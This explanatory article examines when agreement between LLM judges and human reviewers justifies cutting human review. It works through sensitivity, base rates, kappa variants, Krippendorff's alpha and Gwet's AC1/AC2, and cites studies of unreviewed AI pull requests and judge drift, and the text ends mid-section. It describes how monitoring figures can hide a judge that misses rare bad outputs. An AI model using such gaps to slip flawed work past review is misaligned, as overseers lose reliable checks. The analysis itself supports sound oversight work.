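# When agreement rates justify reducing human review of AI outputs

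## The decision to reduce review and the quantities behind it

Many organisations use AI models to check work, including the work of other AI models. The model reads an output, such as a chatbot's answer, a summary or a change to a program, and returns a verdict, which may be a pass or fail, a grade or an approval. Researchers call such a model a large language model (LLM) judge, or simply a judge. An organisation that introduces one often starts by having people check every verdict. After some weeks, they find that they and the judge nearly always agree. Because the checking takes a great deal of staff time, someone proposes that people check only one verdict in ten.

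In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) describes how teams usually make this decision. Experts rate a convenience sample (items that happen to be at hand), and the team compares their ratings with the LLM judge's. If agreement reaches a chosen threshold, the team replaces the experts with the judge and stops using the human ratings. Kim objects that teams do not typically justify the sample size, and that high agreement does not establish that the judge and experts are rating the same thing.

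People can end up checking far less than a tenth of outputs. At Netflix, LLM judges vet the short texts that tell members why the service recommends a title. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that during a series of online experiments, the judges assessed hundreds of thousands of these texts a week, while people rated about 300.

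Many AI-written changes to open-source software have no recorded review. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a contributor proposes a change as a "pull request", which others can inspect before it is added to the project. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Only AI agents had reviewed another 23%, and people visibly took part in 16%. The data come from a 2025 crawl of GitHub, according to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026). A maintainer can read a change without leaving a record. AI authorship also may not explain the missing reviews, because in repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' had no recorded review, compared with 35% of the people's.

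Later figures are mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) traced 2,860 GitHub projects and found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, close to the 14% for human-written ones. In an average project, though, 40% of agent pull requests had no human reviewer except the person who had set the agent to work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) counted only formal reviews by someone other than the author, in open-source AI projects up to June 2026. Such reviews covered about 80% of pull requests with no detected AI use. Coverage was typically eight percentage points lower for pull requests with detected AI use, but this gap vanished when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor.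 For accounts that submit changes in bulk, coverage fell below 30%. Some AI work therefore does get little human review, but the amount depends heavily on the project and on what counts as a review. GitHub records also don't show whether anyone measured a judge's agreement with people before skipping the human check.

### One day of verdicts

Consider a judge that passes or fails 10,000 outputs a day. Of these, 200 are bad outputs, which the judge should fail, and 9,800 are good. Reviewers, the people who check the judge's verdicts, look at every output, and for the moment suppose that they are always right. One day then looks like this:

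| | Judge fails it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad output | 100 | 100 (misses) | 200 |
| Good output | 196 (false alarms) | 9,604 | 9,800 |
| Total | 296 | 9,704 | 10,000 |

The rows depend on the reference label, which is the verdict treated as correct when scoring the judge and usually comes from a reviewer or a panel. The judge and reviewers give the same verdict on 100 + 9,604 outputs, so the agreement rate is 97.0%. The remaining 3% are either misses (bad outputs that the judge passes) or false alarms (good outputs that it fails).

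The table gives three more quantities. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are bad, here 200 in 10,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of bad outputs that the judge fails, here 100 of 200, or 50%. Specificity is the share of good outputs that it passes, here 9,604 of 9,800, or 98%. The last two terms come from medicine. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) defines sensitivity as the probability that a test is positive in a patient with the disease, and specificity as the probability that it is negative in a person without it. Here, a bad output corresponds to the disease. Kong and colleagues, however, use "specificity" for the share of bad texts that their judge rejects, so anyone comparing published figures has to check how each paper defines the terms.

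Of the day's 9,704 agreements, 9,604 are good outputs that the judge correctly passed. The 97% agreement rate therefore mostly reflects how the judge handles good outputs, and it would change for the same judge if the share of bad outputs changed. A judge can reach 97% agreement while passing half of the bad outputs.

When reviewers check every output, they stop all 100 of the bad outputs the judge misses each day. If they check a random tenth, they stop about 10, and about 90 go out. About 176 of the 196 good outputs that the judge wrongly failed also stay rejected. The agreement rate is 97% in both cases.

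Real judges can err in the opposite direction. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, a judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of a model's answers. The judge accepted answers that the raters considered incorrect in only 0.9% of cases, but rejected answers they considered correct in 10.8%. Those figures imply a sensitivity of about 97% and a specificity of 85%. This judge's agreement rate is lower than that of the judge in the table, but without human review it would be much less likely to let bad outputs through. It would also raise many more false alarms.

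The number of outputs that a judge fails is also a poor guide to the number that are bad. The judge in the table fails 296 a day, almost half as many again as the 200 it should. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Written for bad outputs, it is:

true share of bad outputs = (share the judge fails + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

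For the example, this gives (0.0296 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0096 / 0.48 = 0.02, the correct 2%. The formula works only with accurate values for sensitivity and specificity, which also have to come from outputs that people have labelled.

### What a sample can establish

Once people check only some of the outputs, every figure in the table becomes an estimate. The estimates are easiest to defend when they come from a random sample, in which every output has the same chance of being selected. If staff instead check a convenience sample, such as whatever arrives before lunch or looks interesting, their agreement with the judge may differ from the agreement on everything else, and there is no formula for calculating the difference.

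Even in a random sample, the agreement rate varies by chance. Suppose reviewers check 200 outputs from a stream on which the judge and reviewers agree 97% of the time. The number of agreements follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 200 tosses of a coin that lands heads 97% of the time. The average is 194, but 190 or 198 would not be unusual.

A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. A 95% interval comes from a method that, over many repeated samples, produces a range containing the true rate about 95% of the time. The textbook method takes the observed share p in a sample of n items and computes

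p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 194 agreements in 200, this range runs from 94.6% to 99.4%. The method is unreliable when the share is close to 0 or 1, especially in small samples, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes. If the judge and reviewers agreed on all 30 items in a sample, the formula would give exactly 100% with no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) therefore recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval for small evaluations of language models. The Wilson interval adjusts both the centre and the width of the range, giving 93.6% to 98.6% for 194 out of 200 and 89% to 100% for 30 out of 30.

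Checking 200 outputs estimates the agreement rate to within about five points but provides little information about how often the judge misses bad outputs. At a base rate of 2%, a sample of 200 contains about four bad outputs, and roughly one such sample in eleven contains one or none. If there are four and the judge caught two, the Wilson interval for its sensitivity, the share of bad outputs it catches, runs from 15% to 85%. Narrowing that interval requires far more checks.

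### Three claims behind one number

A confidence interval accounts only for random variation in which outputs were sampled. It doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes, and it applies only to the set of outputs the sample came from. These limits matter when a manager cites 97% agreement as a reason to check less. The manager may mean that the judge matches people, that it is right, or that it will stay right when fewer people check, and each claim needs its own evidence.

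Matching people is the most modest of these, and a random sample that both judge and reviewers have labelled can support it directly. But one average can hide very uneven performance. Kim cites work by Kumar and colleagues on empathic communication, in which agreement between experts and a model, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of a reply. Weighted kappa corrects for chance and penalises verdicts more heavily the further apart they are. A team with that spread has grounds to reduce checking on only some aspects. Agreement among several judges does not show that they agree with people. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) warns that "reliability is not validity" because, in its small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, the judges were consistent with one another but not with the three human annotators.

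It is harder to establish whether the judge is right. A reviewer and a judge can both accept the same plausible mistake, so the evidence has to be firmer than an ordinary reviewer's opinion. In programming, running the code sometimes provides that evidence. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared three judges' verdicts on patches (code changes meant to fix a fault) with the results of the projects' own tests. The patches were written by 35 versions of a coding agent for 250 real software issues. For the median agent, the judges accepted 66%, 66% and 40% of the patches that failed the tests, and rejected 10%, 13% and 22% of those that passed. In the terms of the table, two of the three judges had a sensitivity of about 34%. The tests can also be wrong. A separate model, which could see the maintainers' own fix, disputed the test result for 23% of a sample of failed patches that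 most of the judges had accepted. But when Li adjusted for likely test errors of this kind, the judges' average false acceptance rates fell by only two to four percentage points.

A past agreement rate is weak evidence that a judge will stay accurate, because either the outputs or the judge may change. Li's results show how much accuracy can depend on the outputs. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, passed 2% of the failed patches from one agent and 69% of those from another. All three judges accepted a larger share of failed patches from more capable agents, even on the same issues. Li found the same pattern in eight configurations built on different agent software. This association does not prove that better agents cause worse judging, but it is a concern for anyone who validates a judge on this year's agent and plans to use the same judge on next year's. Li also tried correcting a judge's scores for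 a new version of an agent using the judge's error rates on the previous version, but this raised the average error in comparing the two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

The judge may change too, often through a routine upgrade. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a case in which researchers replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 as the judge of a set of proposals, without changing the instructions or the threshold. After the swap, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were different, and the new judge gave 93% of all proposals the same score. An agreement rate measured before the swap would apply only to the old judge.

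Netflix's results are more reassuring, though limited. In every weekly sample of a five-week test, its judges stayed within the range the company had set from its human raters' own performance. Kong and colleagues still collect weekly human ratings because they consider current agreement weak evidence of future agreement.

Cutting review also reduces the evidence that would expose a wrong forecast. With full checking, the reviewers in the example see all 200 bad outputs each day and can recalculate the judge's sensitivity daily. If they check only a random tenth, they see about 20 a day and need ten days to collect the same evidence. Over those ten days, about 900 of the judge's misses go out unchecked, or more if the judge has got worse.

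## Measuring agreement on ordered scales, corrected for chance

Several statistical coefficients correct for easy agreement, such as the agreement on good outputs that makes up most of the running example's 97%. Some also handle ordered scales, such as fine, minor problem and serious problem, where confusing neighbouring levels usually matters less than confusing the two ends. A proposal to reduce review may quote one of these coefficients instead of the raw agreement rate, so it helps to know what each can hide.

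### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960). The calculation starts from how often each rater uses each verdict. In the example, reviewers pass 98% of outputs and the judge passes 97.04%. Suppose they kept to those rates but paid no attention to the outputs. They would both pass an output with probability 0.98 × 0.9704 = 0.9510, and both fail it with probability 0.02 × 0.0296 = 0.0006, so they would agree 95.16% of the time. Kappa measures how much of the remaining gap to 100% they actually close:

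kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For the example, this gives (0.9704 − 0.9516) / (1 − 0.9516) = 0.39. Kappa is 1 when two raters agree on everything, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. A judge that passed every output would agree with the reviewers 98% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

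Cohen meant kappa to be the proportion of agreement left after removing chance agreement. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter from a handbook by the statistician Kilem Gwet, objects that multiplying the two raters' rates gives a probability of agreement only if their ratings are independent. Two competent people's ratings of the same output are not independent, because both people respond to its content. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that, for the whole family of coefficients, nobody observes "chance" agreement, and its value depends on an assumption about how raters would behave without the agreement of interest.

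### Three judges with the same agreement rate

Suppose a reviewer rates 1,000 outputs and finds 900 fine, 80 with a minor problem and 20 with a serious one. Three judges rate the same outputs.

| Judge | Reviewer's rating | Judge: fine | Judge: minor | Judge: serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fine | 870 | 30 | 0 | 900 |
| A | Minor | 30 | 50 | 0 | 80 |
| A | Serious | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
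| B | Fine | 860 | 0 | 40 | 900 |
| B | Minor | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| B | Serious | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| C | Fine | 860 | 40 | 0 | 900 |
| C | Minor | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| C | Serious | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Each judge agrees with the reviewer on 940 outputs. Judge A sometimes confuses "fine" with "minor" but finds every serious problem. Judge B rates all 20 serious problems as "fine" and wrongly gives 40 other outputs the highest rating. Judge C never uses the "serious" rating.

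Cohen's original kappa is 0.67 for judge A, 0.70 for judge B and 0.72 for judge C. This ranks C first and A last, an order few people would choose. The formula considers only whether two ratings match, so rating a serious problem as fine counts the same as rating a minor one as fine.

### Weighted kappa

Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, addressed this by attaching a penalty to each kind of disagreement. With the levels numbered 1, 2 and 3, the usual choices are linear penalties, equal to the distance between the two ratings, and quadratic penalties, equal to the distance squared. Confusing fine with serious then costs two or four times as much as confusing fine with minor. The coefficient is

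weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average expected penalty)

The expected penalty is again the average penalty if the two raters kept their rates but rated independently. One would then choose fine and the other minor with probability 2 × 0.90 × 0.08 = 0.144, minor and serious with probability 0.0032, and fine and serious with probability 0.036. With quadratic penalties, the expected average is 0.144 + 0.0032 + 4 × 0.036 = 0.2912. Judge A is off by one level on 60 of 1,000 outputs, an average penalty of 0.06, so its kappa is 1 − 0.06/0.2912 = 0.79.

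| Coefficient | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted kappa | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.77 |

The problem with judge B shows up under both kinds of weighting, but the problem with judge C shows up under neither. Judge C's weighted agreement is slightly higher than judge A's with linear weights and only slightly lower with quadratic weights.

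A result by Vanbelle and Albert, recounted in Warrens (2012), *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa*, helps explain why. Linear weighted kappa is a weighted average of the simple kappas from every way of cutting the scale in two. The three-level scale has two cuts. Judge C has a kappa of 0.81 at the cut between fine and any problem, and 0 at the cut between serious and everything else. Each kappa is weighted by one minus the expected agreement at its cut. Serious problems are so rare that the cut isolating them gets only 9% of the total weight, so the average is 0.74. Judge A's kappas at the same cuts are 0.67 and 1.00, which is far better for anyone worried about serious problems.

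Quadratic weights are more common in practice, partly because quadratic kappa can be interpreted as an intraclass correlation, a standard measure of how consistently raters score the same items. Warrens nevertheless recommends linear weights for anyone who wants a single figure. He constructs three tables that differ only in how often two raters agree on the middle level of a three-level scale. Across the tables, exact agreement rises from 45% to 68% to 84% and linear kappa rises from 0.34 to 0.54, but quadratic kappa stays at 0.50. Agreement on the middle level has no effect on quadratic kappa when the scale has an odd number of levels and one rater uses them symmetrically. Few streams of mostly good outputs would meet the symmetry condition, so this problem matters less for judges than the weight on rare levels.

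Quadratic weights also tend to give higher figures than linear weights. *The dependence of chance corrected weighted agreement coefficients on the power parameter* cites a comparison in which quadratic kappa exceeded linear kappa in 19 of 20 published tables, and warns that researchers can choose lenient weights to inflate their results.

Cohen's definition allows penalties that reflect the actual consequences of each error, and these do separate the judges. Multiplying linear penalties by ten whenever the judge underrates a serious problem gives a weighted kappa of 0.89 for judge A, 0.18 for judge B and 0.58 for judge C. The factor of ten is arbitrary, and a team that picked it after seeing the results could justify almost any ranking. The team would have to set the penalties first, ideally with the people who would be affected by a missed serious problem.

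### Krippendorff's alpha

Alpha has its origins in content analysis, where several people code the same texts. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (expected disagreement)

Alpha has the same form as weighted kappa but models chance differently. Kappa keeps the two raters' rates separate, while alpha pools all their ratings and takes the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from the pool, without replacement. Alpha also works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which is convenient when each reviewer checked a different subset of outputs.

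The analyst has to choose how alpha measures the distance between levels. If the levels are equally spaced numbers, the distance is the squared difference, and alpha for the three judges matches quadratic kappa to two decimal places. Krippendorff's distance for ordered levels counts the ratings at the two levels and at any level between them, subtracts half of the ratings at the two levels, and squares the result.

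That choice has a large effect when most ratings are the same. Judge C and the reviewer together produce 2,000 ratings: 1,760 fine, 220 minor and 20 serious. The distance is 990 from fine to minor and 120 from minor to serious. These distances are then squared, so confusing fine with minor counts 68 times as much as confusing minor with serious. Ordinal alpha is therefore 0.81 for judge C, well above the 0.68 for judge A and 0.64 for judge B.

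Gwet (2015), in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, objects that these weights depend on the sample and have no straightforward interpretation. The objection is strong for a judge of rare problems, because the weights put the rarest levels closest together, however different their consequences. Anyone who reports alpha should at least state which distance they used.

### High agreement with low kappa

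The opposite complaint about kappa is that it is too harsh. *High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) describes how raters who agree on nearly everything can get a low score. When almost all items fall into one category, the agreement expected by chance is already high, so a few disagreements account for much of the small gap between chance and perfect agreement. The judge in the running example, with 97% agreement and a kappa of 0.39, is a typical case.

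They also noticed that kappa can be higher when two raters use the categories at different rates than when their rates match. For example, judge A's totals are identical to the reviewer's, while judge C reports 140 minor problems and no serious ones. This mismatch lowers the agreement expected by chance from 82% for judge A to 79% for judge C, so judge C gets the higher unweighted kappa even though both judges agree with the reviewer 94% of the time.

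The effect can be extreme. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, two annotators scored the form of summaries. Their scores matched 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, but weighted kappa was −0.11. For a count in the same study whose values were well spread out, kappa was 0.91 with linear weights and 0.85 with quadratic weights. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) found that kappa between people and GPT-4o fell towards zero in groups of search results where nearly every item had the same label.

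Gwet's remedy is a different model of chance. In AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, he argues that raters classify easy items for good reasons and guess only on hard ones, so a correction for chance should apply only to the hard ones. On a hard item, he assumes that two raters agree with probability 1/q, where q is the number of categories. Nobody can see which items were hard, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the ratings are spread. Ratings spread equally over all categories look like guessing, and ratings concentrated in one category do not. If π is the share of all ratings in a category, averaged over the two raters, then

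expected agreement = (sum of π(1 − π) over all categories) / (q − 1)

Putting this into the kappa formula gives a coefficient called AC1. In the running example, expected agreement drops from 95% to 5%, and the coefficient rises from 0.39 to 0.97. In a less lopsided example from the same chapter, two clinicians classified types of back pain and agreed on 65% of patients, giving a kappa of 0.32 and an AC1 of 0.53.

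AC2 is the version for ordered scales, and it gives partial credit for near misses. With quadratic weights on a three-level scale, an error of one level earns 0.75. Expected agreement is the sum of π(1 − π) multiplied by T/(q(q − 1)), where T is the total of the credits over all pairs of levels. In this case T is 6, so the multiplier is 1. Judge A's expected agreement is then 0.183 and its observed agreement, with partial credit, is 0.985, so its AC2 is (0.985 − 0.183) / (1 − 0.183) = 0.98. Judge B gets 0.92 and judge C gets 0.98.

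There are decent arguments for AC1 and AC2. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites simulations of yes-or-no ratings by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao, in which AC1 often varied less between samples than several versions of kappa. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which evaluates legal document recommendations, prefers AC2 because kappa and alpha become unstable when most ratings fall at one level. But *Multi-Label Agreement* also cites Vach and Gerke's warning that AC1 is not a direct substitute for kappa, because it changes the underlying model rather than improving the estimate of the same quantity.

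A more basic problem is that the correction that helps competent raters with a misleadingly low kappa also gives a high score to an AI judge that rates every output fine. Gwet reasons that if every item lands in one category, "then the raters must know what they are doing", but such a judge may be unable to tell good outputs from bad. On the 1,000 outputs above, it would agree with the reviewer 90% of the time. Its kappa would be 0 with any of the weights, but its quadratic AC2 would be 0.96, higher than judge B's.

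A low kappa can be the right warning even when raw agreement is high. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used three small open models to judge whether medical chatbots' answers recommended a test, a scan or a specialist. Each pair agreed on 96% to 98% of the answers, but kappa was 0.000 for both pairs that included Llama and 0.375 for Olmo and Qwen. Across all the questions and pairs, kappa averaged 0.118.

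If Llama never answered yes, those figures imply that Olmo did so for about 2.4% of the answers and Qwen for 3.8%, with an overlap of 1.2%. Kappa calculated from these shares is 0.375, which matches the published value. The overlap would be half of Olmo's yes answers and about a third of Qwen's. AC1 for Llama and Olmo would have been 0.98, even though they shared no yes answers. The models are weak by current standards and were compared with each other instead of with people, but the same arithmetic applies to any judge of rare events.

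A low kappa with high agreement therefore means either that the sample contains too few unusual items to test whether the raters can recognise them, as probably happened with the legal summaries, or that it contains enough and the raters disagree about them. You can tell which from the counts in the table, but not from a second coefficient. Kappa also changes with the base rate, even for the same judge, so comparing it across months or products needs care.

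### Numerical cut-offs

Teams that want a yes-or-no answer usually compare kappa with a threshold. The most familiar scale comes from Landis and Koch's *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* (1977), which labels kappas up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and higher values almost perfect.

On this scale, Judge B's agreement is substantial by unweighted kappa, moderate with linear weights and fair with quadratic weights. Judge C's is substantial by all three and almost perfect by ordinal alpha. The labels don't show which coefficient was used, and people often apply them to coefficients with quite different models of chance. *Detection of grey zones in inter-rater agreement studies* gives another example, in which a single table has a kappa of 0.67 with linear weights and 0.80 with quadratic weights, and a quadratic AC2 of 0.88.

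*A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) gives a more specific rule for automated essay scoring. As one of several criteria, it sets a minimum of 0.70 for quadratic weighted kappa between machine and human scores. Judges A and C pass, and judge B fails. A larger sample would not change the results for A and C, because the usual large-sample formula gives 95% intervals of 0.73 to 0.86 for A and 0.73 to 0.82 for C, both entirely above the threshold. The rule makes more sense for essays, whose scores usually spread over several levels, than for a stream of outputs in which 90% are fine and the main concern is the worst 2%.

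A fixed threshold can also be too strict. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), the source of the 0.17 to 0.86 range that Kim cites, compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with three experts in rating 200 conversations where one person described a problem and another offered support. Across 21 aspects of the support, the median quadratic weighted kappa between Gemini's ratings and the median expert rating was 0.60, and kappa reached 0.70 on only five aspects. The experts agreed with one another no better. The median kappa of the three expert pairs reached 0.70 on only three aspects, so a threshold of 0.70 would have rejected the experts on the other 18.

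Kumar and colleagues consider the usual bands arbitrary and use the experts' own agreement as the benchmark. The experts' median agreement was 0.58, and Gemini reached that level on 15 of the 21 aspects. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because the median of three experts is a steadier target than any one expert. Formal tests against several annotators address this problem directly. The comparison is still more informative than a universal threshold, because it shows which aspects are hard for everyone. Both the experts and the model agreed well on visible behaviour, such as asking questions or giving practical advice, but the experts agreed less about whether a reply conveyed understanding.

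The weakest result, Gemini's kappa of 0.17 on whether the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions, should worry a team planning to cut review. Pairs of experts reached between 0.35 and 0.51 on the same question, and dismissal is the sort of fault reviewers would want to catch. A rare fault can push kappa down, so the coefficient alone does not establish that Gemini failed to recognise dismissal. But a team that saw only the median of 0.60 and the 15 passes out of 21 would have no reason to check.

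### What to report

The full table of counts is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can use it to recalculate every coefficient above with any weights and to work out the consequences of a particular review policy. Suppose people check only outputs that the judge rates minor or serious. Judge A would send them 100 outputs and let 30 minor problems through. Judge B would send 120 and let all 20 serious problems through as fine. Judge C is arguably the best of the three under this policy, since it would send 140, including every minor and serious problem. But if people check only outputs rated serious, judge C is useless, because it sends them nothing and 20 serious problems go out marked as minor.

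Recall for each level is the share of outputs at that level that the judge places there. It extends sensitivity to a scale with several grades.

| Judge | Fine | Minor | Serious | 95% Wilson interval for serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96.7% | 62.5% | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| B | 95.6% | 100% | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| C | 95.6% | 100% | 0% | 0% to 16% |

Judges B and C have the same recall here even though one rates serious problems as fine and the other rates them as minor, so recall cannot replace the full table. Some researchers already report the more harmful errors separately. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses AC1 to measure agreement between models that select studies for a literature review. It also counts the relevant studies each model excludes, because two models with similar overall scores can differ greatly in how many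 they miss.

Reducing the scale to pass and fail before calculating agreement discards this detail and makes the result depend on the cutoff. Kumar and colleagues compared one expert with crowdworkers on whether a reply would make someone feel accepted, trying every possible cutoff on a seven-point scale. F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both misses and false alarms, ranged from 45 to 94.7 on the same ratings.

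Any coefficient also needs a confidence interval. For alpha, software such as the package described in *krippendorffsalpha* (Hughes, 2021) can produce one by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the data and recalculating the coefficient. The right interval depends on whether the conclusion covers only the raters studied or a larger pool they represent. In a small dataset of 12 items and four raters, Gwet found an alpha of 0.74, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 1 for those four raters alone and 0.31 to 1 for the larger pool. A company whose reviewers change from month to month needs the wider interval.

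The sample sizes recommended for kappa can be too small for rare levels. In *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa and the C Ordinal Statistic*, Cicchetti and Fleiss found in simulations that weighted kappa needs at least 20 to 100 cases, depending on the number of levels. A random sample of 100 outputs would include only about two from a level that makes up 2% of the total, too few to estimate recall for that level.

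## How the share of bad outputs changes what agreement means

The agreement rate depends on how well the judge handles each kind of output and on how many of each kind arrive. If reviewers are always right, the judge agrees with them on every bad output it fails and every good output it passes. Therefore

agreement = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

For the running example, this gives 0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.0100 + 0.9604, or 97.04%. Agreement is a weighted average of the judge's two success rates, and specificity gets 98% of the weight. Agreement would be 96.04% if the same judge caught no bad outputs and 98.04% if it caught all of them. A judge that passed every output would score 98%, about a point higher than the judge in the example.

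Real judges have come close to this. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) asked 14 language models whether AI-written feedback on students' faulty Python programs was valid. Most accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. Of the comments that experts labelled, about 7.5% were invalid, so a judge with those two rates would agree with the experts about 91% of the time. A judge that accepted every comment would agree with them about 92.5% of the time. Newer models may be better at rejecting invalid comments, but a high agreement rate alone would not show that they are.

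### The same judge at two base rates

Now suppose that the base rate rises from 2% to 10% and nothing about the judge changes.

| | Base rate 2% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs a day | 200 | 1,000 |
| Caught | 100 | 500 |
| Missed | 100 | 500 |
| Good outputs a day | 9,800 | 9,000 |
| Correctly passed | 9,604 | 8,820 |
| False alarms | 196 | 180 |
| Share of outputs the judge fails | 2.96% | 6.80% |
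| Agreement rate | 97.0% | 93.2% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 95.2% | 84.6% |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.56 |

Agreement is now 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.050 + 0.882 = 0.932. The agreement expected by chance is 0.90 × 0.932 + 0.10 × 0.068 = 0.8456, so kappa is (0.932 − 0.8456) / (1 − 0.8456) = 0.0864 / 0.1544 = 0.56.

When the share of bad outputs rises from 2% to 10%, agreement falls by 8 × 0.48 = 3.84 points, because the judge is right about 98% of good outputs but only half of bad ones. Kappa rises because it measures the judge against chance, and chance agreement falls by almost 11 points. The judge's lead over chance grows by a factor of 4.6, from 0.0188 to 0.0864, while the largest possible lead grows by a factor of only 3.2, from 0.0484 to 0.1544. Reviewers can also rely much more on a "fail" verdict, because the share of failed outputs that are false alarms drops from two-thirds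 to about a quarter.

Neither figure measures the fivefold increase in misses. A team that required a kappa of 0.5 before cutting review would keep full review at a base rate of 2% and cut it at 10%. A team that required 95% agreement would do the reverse. The agreement rule is safer here only because this judge's sensitivity is lower than its specificity. For a judge whose specificity is lower, such as the legal one in *Beyond Case Law*, agreement would rise as bad answers became more common.

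Base rates can also differ widely between products at the same time. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge to flag coding agents that consumed excessive computing resources. When all three agents used GPT-5 on the same code-generation tasks, the judge flagged 1% of runs by smolagents, 5% by OpenHands and 35% by Agno. Some of those verdicts may be wrong, but if the true rates were about 1% for smolagents and 35% for Agno, the judge in the running example would have agreement rates of about 97.5% and 81.2% on those two agents.

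### A different mix or different outputs

The calculation for 10% assumes that the extra bad outputs resemble the old ones, so the judge still catches half of them. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same if only the share of bad outputs changes, but sensitivity may change if the new bad outputs differ in kind from the old ones.

In January 2025, the music streaming service Deezer was finding about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, around 10% of its uploads (Griffin, 2025, *Huge number of AI-generated songs on streaming services exposed by Deezer*). By June 2026, the figure was about 90,000 a day, and over half of all uploads on peak days (Deezer, 2026, *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads*). Deezer says its detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made ones. If those rates held throughout, the detector's accuracy fell only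 from 99.97% to 99.90%, while the number of AI tracks it missed rose from about 20 a day to 180.

It is less certain that the rates held. The detector looks for traces in the audio that differ from one music generator to another, so a popular new generator could lower its sensitivity. Deezer researchers Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) reached 99.8% accuracy in tests of an early version but warned, in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, about music from models that a detector had not seen. Deezer has since reported progress on that problem.

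Security reports to curl, an open-source tool for transferring data, show that the base rate can stay the same while the items change. The project received a flood of worthless AI-written reports during 2025, and on February 1, 2026 it closed its rewards programme for reports. By April, according to a maintainer's post, *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the share of reports that described a confirmed vulnerability was back to 15–16%, about the same as in 2024. But almost all of the reports now used AI, they came at twice the 2025 rate, and more of the unconfirmed ones described real bugs that were not vulnerabilities. A filter that had learned to reject the invalid reports of 2024 would face much more plausible ones, and the share of valid reports would not reveal the change.

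A judge's accuracy can depend on which system's outputs it is judging. Li found this with coding agents, and Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found it outside programming. Mistral Large judged two small models' answers to biology questions. Fiedler summarised its accuracy as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. The result was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers but 0.09 on Gemma 3's, where the 95% interval included zero. The judge was especially poor at rejecting Gemma's wrong answers. On mathematics questions, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance.

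The two kinds of change can also offset each other in the share of outputs the judge fails. Suppose the base rate in the running example rises to 10%, but the new bad outputs are subtler and sensitivity drops to 10%. The judge then fails 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 2.8% of outputs, slightly fewer than before, but misses rise from 100 to 900 a day. The judge's verdicts would look normal, so people have to check some of the outputs it passes to detect the problem.

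### Estimating the base rate from the judge's verdicts

When only the mix has changed, the judge's verdicts are enough to estimate the new base rate. The share of outputs that the judge fails consists of caught bad outputs and false alarms:

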